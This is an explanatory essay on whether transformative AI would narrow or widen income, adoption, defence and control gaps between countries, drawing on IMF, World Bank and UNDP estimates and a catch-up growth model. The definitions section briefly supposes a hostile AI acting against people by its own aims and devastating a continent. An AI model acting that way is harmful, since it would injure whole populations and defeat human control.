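# Whether Transformative AI Would Affect All Regions Alike or Drive Them Apart

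## What it means for the effects of AI to be uniform or to diverge

Advanced artificial intelligence could change every country in much the same way, or it could make some countries rich and safe while others stay poor and vulnerable. Economists call a narrowing gap between countries convergence and a widening gap divergence, and both words apply to safety and power as well as to income. A uniform effect can be bad, such as a disaster that strikes every country equally. The three main questions are whether incomes and power would diverge between countries, whether defences against hostile AI could exist in some places and not in others, and what would happen if several powerful AI systems competed or fought.

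### The main terms

The term *transformative AI* comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky's 2016 *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is based on effects on the world, so a system could qualify without matching people at everything.

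Readers tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative" implies. Consultants already spoke of AI "transforming" business in the 2010s, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that such changes fall far short of Karnofsky's standard. To show the scale intended, Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars. World income shows no such break yet. In June, the World Bank (2026) forecast that global growth would fall from 2.9% in 2025 to 2.5% in 2026, with much of the fall due to the conflict in the Middle East.

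Developers train an AI model by running enormous numbers of calculations over data. *Compute* means the chips and data centres that do this work and later run the finished model. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. Many frontier developers keep their models' parameters, the numbers that training produces, on machines they control, and sell access that they can withdraw. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the parameters, so anyone with enough compute can download and run a copy. This gives countries with no large AI company a way to run capable systems themselves, but it gives criminals the same ability. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

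An *aligned* AI reliably pursues what its developers or users intend. A *hostile* AI acts against people, either because of its own aims or because a person or state directs it to. A military AI that obeys its government perfectly is aligned with that government but hostile to the country it attacks, so solving alignment would not by itself make every region safe.

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explicitly defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Whether a technology provides this advantage depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since the dominant party has to stay safe from attack afterwards.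 A hostile AI could therefore devastate a continent without having a decisive strategic advantage.

A *region* is a country, or a group of countries that share markets, laws or defences. Which countries to group together depends on the question. Iceland belongs with the European Union for most trade, and with the United States and the rest of NATO for defence.

### Four ways in which effects can differ

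The effects of AI can differ between regions in size, timing, sign, and who controls the outcome. Most talk of a "gap" is about size, which can be compared as a ratio or as a dollar difference. Suppose one country earns $60,000 per person a year and another $4,000, and both incomes double. The ratio stays at 15 to 1, while the dollar difference grows from $56,000 to $112,000. If the poorer country reaches $10,000 instead of $8,000, the ratio falls to 12 to 1, but the dollar difference still nearly doubles. Economists who study catch-up usually use the ratio, because the dollar difference widens in almost any period of growth.

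Timing matters even if every region eventually gets the same technology. A region that gets it late loses the income it would have earned in the meantime, and the delay can widen the gap further if growth in the leading economies is accelerating. How long a region can wait without serious harm depends on the technology. Waiting ten years for a better crop-planning tool means smaller harvests in those years, while a security patch that arrives even a week after an attack may be worth very little.

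A difference in sign means that one region gains while another loses. Garment-making in Bangladesh may be an example. Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* cites estimates that automation could remove as many as 60% of the jobs in the country's garment sectors by 2030, while factories in richer countries would need less low-wage labour from abroad. That figure is the upper end of a forecast for one industry, and new work could offset some of the loss, so it is weak evidence that Bangladesh as a whole would end up poorer. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) describes another possible loss, in which countries with fragile, fossil-fuelled power grids host energy-intensive data centres for the rest of the world, bear the environmental harm and keep little of the value. Gross domestic product (GDP) could hide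 this loss because it counts what a country produces, including profits that then go to owners abroad.

Control is the hardest of the four to measure. Schellekens (2025), in *The Next Great Divergence*, a presentation by UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, warns that governments with weak regulators will come to rely on foreign "black box" systems that they cannot audit. Such a country may get excellent service for years but still have no say when the supplier changes the terms. In the most extreme case, a temporary lead could become permanent. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) says that whoever is ahead in that case "may get to write the rules" for everyone else.

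A region can do well on its own income and fall behind on everything else. The numbers here are invented.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person at the start | $60,000 | $4,000 |
| Income per person after 20 years | $240,000 | $8,000 |
| Year in which most firms use AI productively | Year 5 | Year 15 |
| Yearly losses to cyberattack, as a share of income | Fall from 1% to 0.5% | Rise from 1% to 2% |
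| Who can switch off the AI systems in use | A's own government and firms | Firms in A, under A's laws |

Region B has doubled its income in twenty years. That is growth of about 3.5% a year, a little above the 3% per person that the World Bank (2026) projected in January for developing economies this year. On income alone, the period was a success for B, and its people are far better off even after the extra losses to cyberattack. But A's income has gone from 15 times B's to 30 times, the technology reached B ten years later than A, online safety got worse in B while it improved in A, and A could now shut down much of B's economy.

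All of this concerns gaps between countries, which can move in the opposite direction from gaps within them. If a poor country's income doubles and the richest tenth of its people collect the whole increase, the country is catching up even though the other nine-tenths gain nothing. Differences within countries can be sharp. UNDP reports that 4.7% of women's jobs in a recent sample were highly exposed to automation by AI, compared with 2.4% of men's. Differences between countries are often larger. The average income in Singapore is nearly two hundred times that in Afghanistan.

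### The Great Divergence

The Industrial Revolution is the usual precedent for a technology that drove countries apart. In 1800 income per person in Britain was about 5 times that in Mali, by Coefficient Giving's figures, and today it is about 25 times, even though the technology eventually reached both countries. These numbers are rough. Nobody has a direct estimate for Mali from before 1950, so the 1800 ratio rests on estimates for West Africa and could be anywhere from 4 to 6. Today's ratio adjusts for Mali's lower prices; at market exchange rates it is nearer 45 or 50.

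Britain had to outgrow Mali by only about 0.7 percentage points a year for the ratio of its income per person to Mali's to rise fivefold over some 225 years. If Britain's income per person has risen about twelvefold since 1800, Mali's has still more than doubled.

The historian Kenneth Pomeranz named this split between Europe and Asia the "Great Divergence" in 2000, and argued that the Yangzi Delta, the richest part of China, was as developed as Britain as late as 1800. Newer data put the split earlier. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, reconstruct output per person from records such as local gazetteers, tax returns and farm accounts. They find that the Delta was roughly level with Britain and the Netherlands until about 1700, but at around half the Dutch level by the 1820s. UNDP's statement that there was "almost no income gap" between regions in 1800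 is therefore too strong.

The Delta's income also fell in absolute terms while Britain's rose, so this is a historical case of a difference in sign. Broadberry and Zhai point to largely domestic causes. China's population grew again after the wars of the seventeenth century, and farmland did not keep pace. Productivity, measured as output beyond what extra labour and capital account for, was mostly shrinking in the Delta and growing in Britain. One region can therefore decline during another's boom without the boom causing it, and anyone who blames AI for a decade of decline in a poor country will have to rule out domestic causes.

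### The recent convergence, and its stall

For most of the twentieth century, poor countries as a group did not catch up with rich ones, but the trend turned from about 1990. *Converging to Convergence*, by Kremer, Willis and You, compared countries' incomes with their later growth and found that incomes diverged at 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995 and converged at 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015. At the later rate, an income gap of 25 to 1 would take about a century to shrink to 5 to 1.

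Researchers disagree about where the narrowing came from. In *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian credited mainly faster growth in developing countries, while Kremer and colleagues also gave weight to slower growth in rich countries. In the IMF working paper *Convergence from Above*, Imam (2026) attributes about a third of the convergence between 1960 and 2019 to compression near the top of the income range. In this account, some economies had higher incomes than their investment, demographics and education could support, and they grew slowly as they adjusted. The gap can therefore narrow because rich countries are stagnating, and it can also widen while everyone becomes better off.

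The catch-up may already be over. Patel and his co-authors, who had announced the new era in 2021, published an essay called *We Were Wrong About Convergence* in January 2026. According to *Is GDP a Kind of Factory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, they now think the trend has reversed. The LessWrong essay also cites the writer David Oks, who argues that the catch-up was a by-product of China's building boom. In his account, countries that sold China copper, iron, soybeans and oil grew, then their growth collapsed when Chinese demand slowed in the mid-2010s. World Bank figures are consistent with at least a stall. The bank expects that by 2028, developing economies other than China and India will together have gone nearly a decade without narrowing their income gap with advanced economies. It estimates that the gap grew by about 10% for the poorest countries between 2019 and 2025.

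The Center for Global Development worried that AI might undo the gains made since 2000, which assumes that those gains were continuing. On the newer figures, catch-up had already stopped in much of the world when AI arrived, so further divergence would continue a trend that had other causes. The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, has nonetheless warned that AI "could widen rather than narrow the gap" unless poorer economies have what they need to profit from it, as Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports.

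### How wealth, protection and conflict connect

A gap in wealth can become a gap in defence, because compute, security engineers and armed forces all cost money. The Center for Global Development lists defence among the industries in which AI could strengthen the hold of rich countries. A gap in defence then affects which countries can stand up to others, since a government that cannot protect its power grid or data centres has little bargaining power in a confrontation. Weak defences can in turn reduce wealth, since attacks destroy it and investors avoid places that cannot stop them. The winner of a conflict may also decide who gets the technology afterwards.

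Mali went through something like this sequence. France, which had industrialised, conquered the territory in the late nineteenth century and ruled it until 1960. The ratio of 25 to 1 does not measure the loss of self-government, which may have mattered as much to the people living there as the lost growth.

But the connection is loose, so an answer about incomes does not settle the other two questions. Poor countries can rely on a richer ally's defences or use security software that someone else paid for, and rich countries have more networked machinery to attack. Some poor states are also dangerous. North Korea has nuclear weapons, while its far richer neighbours South Korea and Japan have none of their own.

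## How access to AI and its expected gains differ between countries today

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI models. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August, lists seventeen leading publicly traded AI companies. Eleven are headquartered in the United States and two in China. The other four, in South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, make chips or the machines that produce them.

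Few other countries could afford to join them. The World Bank puts the 2026 capital spending of five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at $775 billion. Argentina's entire GDP in 2025 was $681 billion, and Bangladesh's was $458 billion. A country can invest only part of its GDP, so the gap in what each could build is even larger. The American companies own the new compute but build some of it abroad. Even so, a country that hosts a data centre still depends on foreign chips.

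Some countries train their own models, mainly to handle local languages better. Examples include Sarvam AI's models in India, Falcon in the United Arab Emirates, and InkubaLM, which the company Lelapa AI trained in five African languages. Others earn money by supplying parts. Developing countries account for about half of world exports of the products that go into AI systems, and China, Mexico and Malaysia are the largest exporters among them.

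### Use per person

Many more countries use AI than build it. Microsoft regularly estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at least once in a given period. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), Microsoft scales up anonymised data from its own platforms to each country's population. Coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

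Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) described a widening divide between the Global North and the Global South, roughly richer and poorer countries. In the table, the figures for early 2026 come from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, and the latest figures come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
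|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South has widened by two percentage points since late 2025, but the ratio has hardly changed. In the second quarter, use grew slightly faster in the South relative to its starting level (5.2%, against 4.7% in the North).

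The United States leads in building AI but ranks 21st in using it, at 33.0%, far behind the United Arab Emirates (above 70%) and Singapore (64.3%).

The poorest countries use AI far less than the average for the Global South. The World Bank reports that by April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The ratio between the highest and lowest rates is about 36 to 1, but this excludes people who are offline. The Center for Global Development puts internet access at 93% of people in high-income countries and 27% in low-income ones. Together, these figures imply a ratio of more than 100 to 1 for the whole population. Both sets of figures predate 2026, so the current ratio could be quite different.

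Use of Anthropic's Claude models follows a similar pattern. In September 2025, Anthropic found that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's working-age population, compared with 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. Across countries, 1% higher GDP per person went with 0.7% higher use. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person, so use would be spread more evenly than income.

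Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that the link between income and AI use does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Language also affects use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. This barrier can shrink quickly. Microsoft partly credits AI's better performance in Asian languages for the rapid growth in Asia in early 2026. The *AI Diffusion Report* also estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI (electricity, an internet connection and a device).

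The gap in AI adoption between businesses in different countries can be small. The World Bank surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand and found that about a fifth of those with 5 to 19 workers had adopted AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But the survey covered only formally registered firms with at least five workers. More than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves, so a survey of this kind misses most workers there.

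### The IMF's estimate of who gains

How much a country uses AI does not by itself show how much richer it will become. The most detailed attempt to estimate the gains is *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025). It assumes a rise in productivity in a benchmark country and scales that rise for every other region by three factors.

- *Exposure* is the share of workers in jobs whose tasks overlap heavily with what AI can do.
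- *Preparedness* is an index from 0 to 1 that averages scores for digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation.
- *Access* is 1 if a region can get the chips, data and models it needs, and less if it cannot.

The formula multiplies them:

productivity gain in a region = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure in the region) ÷ (preparedness × exposure in the benchmark country) × access

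The economists then split each region's gain among three sectors according to each sector's exposure. In services that countries trade little, such as health care, education and retail, the United States scores 0.77 for preparedness and 0.67 for exposure, which multiply to 0.52. Low-income countries score 0.35 and 0.47, which multiply to 0.16. With full access, a low-income country therefore gets about 32% of the American productivity gain in these services. In farming, mining and most manufacturing, it gets only about 18%, because so much of the work is manual.

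Estimates of each country's gains from AI depend on the American productivity gain used as a benchmark, and economists' forecasts of that gain differ by a factor of ten. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by about 0.7% in total over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's median estimate is 6.8%. Much of the disagreement is about the share of tasks that firms will find it profitable to hand to AI, which is 4.6% in Acemoglu's calculation and 30% in Aghion and Bunel's. Cerutti and colleagues modeled a low case with a ten-year American gain of 1.5% and a high case with a gain of 4.3%.

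Finally, they fed these gains into the IMF's model of the world economy, in which households save, firms invest and trade, and central banks set interest rates. Higher productivity makes investment more profitable, so firms add capital and output rises by more than productivity does. The table shows how much higher GDP would be after ten years with AI than without it, if every country had full access.

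| Region | Preparedness | GDP gain, high case | GDP gain, low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 0.64 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging markets in Asia and the former Soviet Union | 0.50 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
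| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 0.35 | 2.2% | 0.7% |

China's expected gains are smaller than its preparedness would suggest because much of its economy is manufacturing, where AI applies to fewer jobs. The paper notes that this estimate could be too low if AI improves factory robots as well as office work.

Two further scenarios vary the high case. In the first, export controls or shortages cut access to 0.5 for low-income countries and for emerging markets other than China. Their GDP gains fall by about one percentage point on average, leaving the American gain more than three times that of low-income countries. In the second, each poorer group raises its preparedness to the level of its best-prepared member, which narrows the gap but does not close it. The Asian group matches Malaysia, and the Latin American, Middle Eastern and African group matches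 Chile.

The headline finding is that advanced economies could gain twice as much as low-income countries, but this would widen the gap between them only slightly. If American GDP ends up 5.4% higher after ten years and that of low-income countries 2.7% higher, the ratio between them rises by about 2.6%, for example from 25 to 1 to 25.7 to 1. The gap for the poorest countries recently widened by 10% in six years, and AI had little to do with it.

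The model leaves out foreign ownership, which probably makes its estimate too low because it omits the profits that an American company would collect from AI businesses it owns abroad. But AI also makes services cheaper in rich countries, and in the model this pushes the dollar down against poorer countries' currencies, so the gap at market exchange rates would grow by less than the GDP figures imply.

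The World Bank's estimate is much larger. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises the potential growth of advanced economies in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year, and that of developing countries from 4.1% to 4.9%. Developing countries would still grow faster in total, but their advantage would shrink from 2.9 points to 1.3. Per person, it would be smaller still, since their populations are growing faster. About two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains comes from wider adoption in advanced economies, so developing countries could reduce at least that part by adopting AI more widely.

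### Jobs at risk and jobs that could gain

The IMF's exposure measure does not distinguish jobs that AI could replace from jobs it could improve. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) separates these two groups for 135 countries with 67% of the world's workers. Researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank wrote the study, using an index that the ILO built with NASK, Poland's National Research Institute.

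To build the index, the ILO and NASK scored nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations for how easily generative AI could do them. They based the scores on a survey of 1,640 workers, expert review and AI models. Each occupation has an average score and a measure of how much the scores of its tasks vary. If the average is high and the scores vary little, as in clerical work, AI could take over most of the job. If some tasks score high and others low, AI is more likely to help the worker. The researchers applied these scores to each country's mix of occupations and filled gaps in the data with data from similar countries.

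An estimated 32% of jobs in high-income countries are exposed to generative AI, compared with about 15% in low-income ones. Most of the difference comes from jobs that AI could automate. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) puts the share of jobs at risk of automation at 14.2% in high-income countries and 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones. The shares that could become more productive are closer, at 18.7% and 16.2%. On these figures alone, the balance favors poorer countries, which have more than three jobs that could become more productive for each one at risk, compared with 1.3 in rich countries.

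Lack of internet access removes much of this advantage. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed to AI in some way, but only a tenth of the people in them are online. AI could help shop assistants, for example, by managing stock or answering customers. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland have internet access, but only 4.3% do in Guinea-Bissau. Across the 49 countries for which Gmyrek and colleagues could estimate access, 67 million of the 442 million workers whom AI could help were offline.

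The jobs most at risk of automation are mostly office jobs, and the people in them usually already have internet access. In low-income countries, 13.2% of graduates work in these at-risk jobs, and 72% of those graduates have internet access. These are some of the better jobs in a poor economy, and women hold a large share of the clerical ones. The researchers conclude that developing countries may feel the disruption from AI before the benefits.

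This is an inference from who is online now, and nobody has yet observed that order of events across countries. Early evidence on jobs partly contradicts it. The World Bank reports that the launch of ChatGPT reduced demand for automatable jobs much less in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones. Within India and China, however, employers advertised fewer white-collar jobs exposed to AI, and entry-level applicants were hit hardest. One large freelance platform reported a 39% fall in jobs outsourced to developing countries in 2025, though other studies find that AI increases outsourcing or has no measurable effect. In a country like the Philippines, which relies on call centres, a client abroad may decide whether to automate, in which case local internet access would be a poor guide to the risk.

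Both the possible benefits and the risks may be smaller than the index suggests. Gmyrek and colleagues also compared the work people do in the same occupation across 46 countries, and found that workers in poorer countries do much less of the non-routine analytical work that generative AI does best. For example, an office manager in Kenya may spend more of the day on paper files than one in Belgium.

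### The UNDP and the White House on a second Great Divergence

In December 2025 and January 2026, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the US government each published a paper on whether AI would repeat the Great Divergence of the nineteenth century. UNDP accepts that AI could help poor countries skip stages of development, but expects the forces pulling countries apart to be stronger. It distinguishes a capability gap, in which richer countries are better able to use AI, from a vulnerability gap, in which poorer countries are less able to absorb the harm. For example, a rich government can pay to retrain displaced workers, while Vietnam or the Philippines may lack the money. The capability gap includes basic skills. In Asia and the Pacific, only one in four city dwellers and fewer than one in five rural residents can use simple spreadsheet functions.

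The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* considers whether AI will lead to a second Great Divergence and treats the answer as uncertain. It compares countries on AI investment, performance and adoption, then describes President Trump's efforts to keep the United States ahead, including deregulation, new infrastructure and technology exports.

The two papers share much of their diagnosis but have different goals. UNDP wants governments to steer AI towards convergence, while the White House wants American "dominance". These goals conflict more over control than over income, because cheap American AI services could raise incomes in a country like Kenya while making it more dependent on a foreign supplier.

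### The case for AI as an equaliser

Poor countries are short of doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers, and training more of them takes a generation. If AI can supply some of that expertise, it should be worth more where experts are scarce. This is the main reason to expect convergence, and the World Bank even suggests that developing countries could make a century's progress in ten years.

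Cheap access strengthens the case that AI could help poorer countries catch up. Lower-income countries adopted the steam engine widely about 80 years after high-income countries began using it, and computers and the internet about 20 years after. By contrast, middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Some AI services work by text message or voice call on a basic phone, so users do not always need a smartphone. Local developers can adapt open-weight models without paying to train their own. Kenya has skipped a stage of development before. Cerutti and colleagues point out that its M-Pesa service brought payments and loans by mobile phone to people who had never had a bank branch nearby.

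Researchers have tested parts of this argument in poorer countries. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly an extra year of learning, for about $5 each. In a randomised trial across 40 health facilities in Kenya, mothers with access to a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more about their health and sought care more often. In Bangladesh, AI image analysis let clinics screen nearly 40% more patients a day for an eye disease caused by diabetes. In the Indian state of Telangana, farmers changed their plans in response to AI weather forecasts, and some saved as much as $560.

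AI tools have also failed. In Nigeria, a medical tool developed with data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Because the lighting in clinics differed from that in its training images, an eye-screening system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures nurses took. Local data can fix such problems, but the evidence needed to find them is scarce. According to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

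The evidence that AI helps less skilled workers most is weaker in poor countries. Studies of customer support, writing and programming find that AI lets less experienced people do more advanced work. But when small-business owners in Kenya received an AI adviser on WhatsApp, only those whose businesses were already doing well benefited, because they were better at choosing and applying the advice. In China, firms that were already highly productive also gained the most. If people need good judgement to benefit from AI advice, AI could widen gaps even among those who have access to it.

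Even the successful trials do not show that countries will converge. They compare people who had an AI tool with people in the same country who did not, so they do not measure whether Ghanaian pupils gained more than American ones would have. They also track test scores, clinic visits or farm spending over a short period, and it is still unknown whether these add up to faster national growth. The tutor in Ghana is still a strong result because pupils gained despite the usual obstacles of weak networks and old phones. A lack of electricity might be harder to work around, as about a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no regular supply.

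### Forecasts for a weaker technology

None of these estimates describes transformative AI. In the IMF's high case, AI raises world GDP by nearly 4% over ten years, less than two years of growth at the 2026 rate. By comparison, the Industrial Revolution eventually multiplied incomes many times over. The exposure scores also assume that AI works mainly on text, images and other office material, and that jobs stay much as they are now.

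More capable AI could leave poor countries better or worse off than their current ranking implies. A low score for preparedness partly reflects a shortage of skilled people, which would matter less if AI could do the skilled work itself. But many workers in poor countries are safe from automation at present because their jobs are manual. Gmyrek and colleagues found that no more than 10% of employment in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe is exposed to generative AI. Robots that could farm, sew and build would remove that protection. An earlier study by Alonso and co-authors, cited by Cerutti and colleagues, modelled robots that replace unskilled labour and found that GDP could fall in developing countries while advanced economies gained.

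## How a fixed delay in adopting AI becomes a growing income gap

A country can fall far behind even if it eventually gets everything that AI has to offer, because the same delay leaves a larger income gap when the leading economies are growing faster. If one country follows the same path as another but ten years behind, the leader will be about 1.2 times as rich if both grow at 2% a year (1.02^10), and about 5.2 times as rich if both grow at 18% (1.18^10). These figures illustrate compound growth and are not a forecast. Coefficient Giving compares the effect to a bicycle race, in which a 30-second gap becomes a longer distance once the leader reaches a downhill stretch.

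### Tasks, machines and growth

Coefficient Giving's estimate of the gap rests on a model that Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, describes in full. It treats an economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes, each of which either people or machines can do. Output is

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f)

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and f is the share of tasks that machines do. If machines do 40% of the tasks, K spreads over those tasks and the workers spread over the other 60%. Every task is necessary, so a firm with a hundred delivery trucks still needs somebody to do its taxes.

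The share f matters because an economy can build machines far faster than it can expand its workforce. Suppose the stock of machines doubles while the workforce stays the same. Output rises by 32% if machines do 40% of the tasks, by 87% if they do 90%, and by 100% if they do all of them. In the last case, a shortage of workers no longer limits growth, because machines make both the goods and the next machines.

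AI raises f along an S-shaped curve. At first, few tasks are worth automating. Falling machine costs then make many more worthwhile within a few years, until only the hardest are left. Latham-Proença assumes the whole curve takes 15 years in the leading economies, including China. Software and research might take only a few of those years, while factories, power, transport and regulation might take about another decade. Annual growth in the leading economies rises from 2% to 18%. Poorer countries follow the same curve D years later.

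### Why poorer countries would be late

Coefficient Giving gives four reasons for the delay, and low wages are the easiest to quantify. Suppose a robot does one person's job and costs its owner $50,000 a year, including power and repairs. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, the robot saves the employer $15,000 a year. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the robot would cost the employer $48,000 a year more than the worker does.

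The robot may also cost more in Lilongwe than in Seattle. Interest rates are higher in poor countries, and an investment boom in the leading economies could raise them further by drawing capital away. Machines also need reliable electricity, engineers, data and managers who can reorganise a firm around them. China can put a new robot into an existing car factory, while Zambia would have to build the factory first. Similarly, many early tractors in sub-Saharan Africa stood idle for lack of credit, fuel and repair shops (Imam and Temple, 2026, *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*).

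The remaining reason is that poor countries have fewer of the cognitive jobs that AI is likely to automate first. Banking, law and software make up much of the American economy, while Mali relies more on farming and mining. The OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) warns that poorer countries may benefit less because they have few knowledge-intensive services.

The model combines low wages, costly capital and missing inputs into a single number, the country's cost disadvantage. This is how much worse the cost of a machine compares with the cost of a worker there than in a leading economy. If the disadvantage is tenfold, machine costs have to fall by another factor of ten before a task becomes worth automating in the poorer country. The delay is the time this takes:

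D = (years for machine costs to halve) × log₂(cost disadvantage)

A tenfold fall in costs takes about 3.3 halvings, so if costs halve every three years, the delay is about ten years. The formula does not include the shortage of cognitive jobs, because that shortage changes the mix of tasks in an economy rather than the cost of each task.

On wages alone, the disadvantage in the robot example is 32.5 to 1, which gives a delay of 15 years. But the delay depends on the cost of a finished task, and a worker with poor equipment gets less done. If the worker in Lilongwe does a third as much in a year as the one in Seattle, the disadvantage falls to about 11 to 1 and the delay to just over ten years.

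### What past technologies suggest about the delay

Latham-Proença could not measure the cost disadvantage directly, so relied on history. The main evidence is Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), which covers 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. For each technology in each country, they fitted a curve to its use over time, such as telephone lines relative to GDP. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means the country used it less intensively after it arrived, even allowing for the country's income.

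The table shows average results for some of these technologies. The sample of countries varies by technology, so small differences between the averages mean little.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average years from invention to arrival | Average intensity of use, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
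| Harvesters | 1912 | 36 | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

The delay before new technologies arrive has shrunk faster in poor countries than in rich ones. But the gap in how intensively countries use those technologies has widened, by about 0.5% a year on average in non-Western countries. Western incomes were 1.9 times those of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in the spread of technology account for about three-quarters of that increase. Late arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains most of it in the twentieth.

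These times are measured from invention, so they include the wait in rich countries too. The slowest tenth of countries got the internet and personal computers about six years after the fastest tenth, and mobile phones about eight years after. Latham-Proença adds a few years to account for weaker use after the technology arrives, which gives a central estimate of ten years, but also takes delays of 15 or 20 years seriously.

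The gap in intensity of use has not widened steadily. It was smaller for personal computers and the internet than for cars and harvesters, which need fuel, roads and spare parts. AI that runs on a phone may spread like the internet. But if most of the growth comes from robots and automated factories, AI may spread more like harvesters, and the delay could be longer than ten years.

### The central result

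The estimate compares two income paths for the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. In one, the AI boost arrives at the same time as in the leading economies, and in the other, ten years later. Both start at $4,200 per person, with ordinary growth of 2.5% a year. The incomes below come from running the published equations with the central settings.

| Years since the takeoff began | Growth in leading economies | Income with no delay | Income with a ten-year delay | Ratio |
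|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | $4,200 | $4,200 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.4% | $5,000 | $4,800 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 12.2% | $7,600 | $5,400 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 18% | $17,000 | $6,400 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 18% | $42,800 | $9,700 | 4.4 |
| 25 | 18% | $107,900 | $21,800 | 4.95 |

After 25 years, people on the delayed path have about a fifth of the income they would have had with no delay. Their income has still risen fivefold, to nearly three times the $7,800 they would have had with ordinary growth alone.

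The gap with the leading economies still widens. Incomes there rise about 23-fold, so a ratio of 20 to 1 at the start becomes about 87 to 1. The ratio between Britain and Mali took two centuries to widen by a similar factor. In the table, the delay has cost poorer countries only 4% of their income five years into the takeoff, so a small loss in early data would be poor evidence that the delay is harmless.

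Once both paths have received the full boost, the ratio between them is e^(B×D), where e is about 2.718, B is the rise in the annual growth rate and D is the delay in years. With a rise of 16 percentage points and a delay of ten years, the ratio is e^1.6, or about 4.95. This is higher than the 4.3 obtained by dividing 5.2 by 1.2 because the model compounds growth continuously. The length of the takeoff affects when the gap opens but not its final size.

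Coefficient Giving values each year cut from the delay at $42.6 trillion in today's money, more than a third of the world's annual output. Latham-Proença calls the central number "too fragile for a literal bet" but is more confident that fast growth makes even a modest delay expensive.

Cheap imports would soften the effects of the income gap somewhat. If automated factories abroad sell electric cars or medicines at a fraction of today's price, a Malawian family gains even if its income barely changes. But the family still needs some income to buy them, and cheap imports do not lower the price of land or local nursing care.

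### If growth stays modest or robots disappoint

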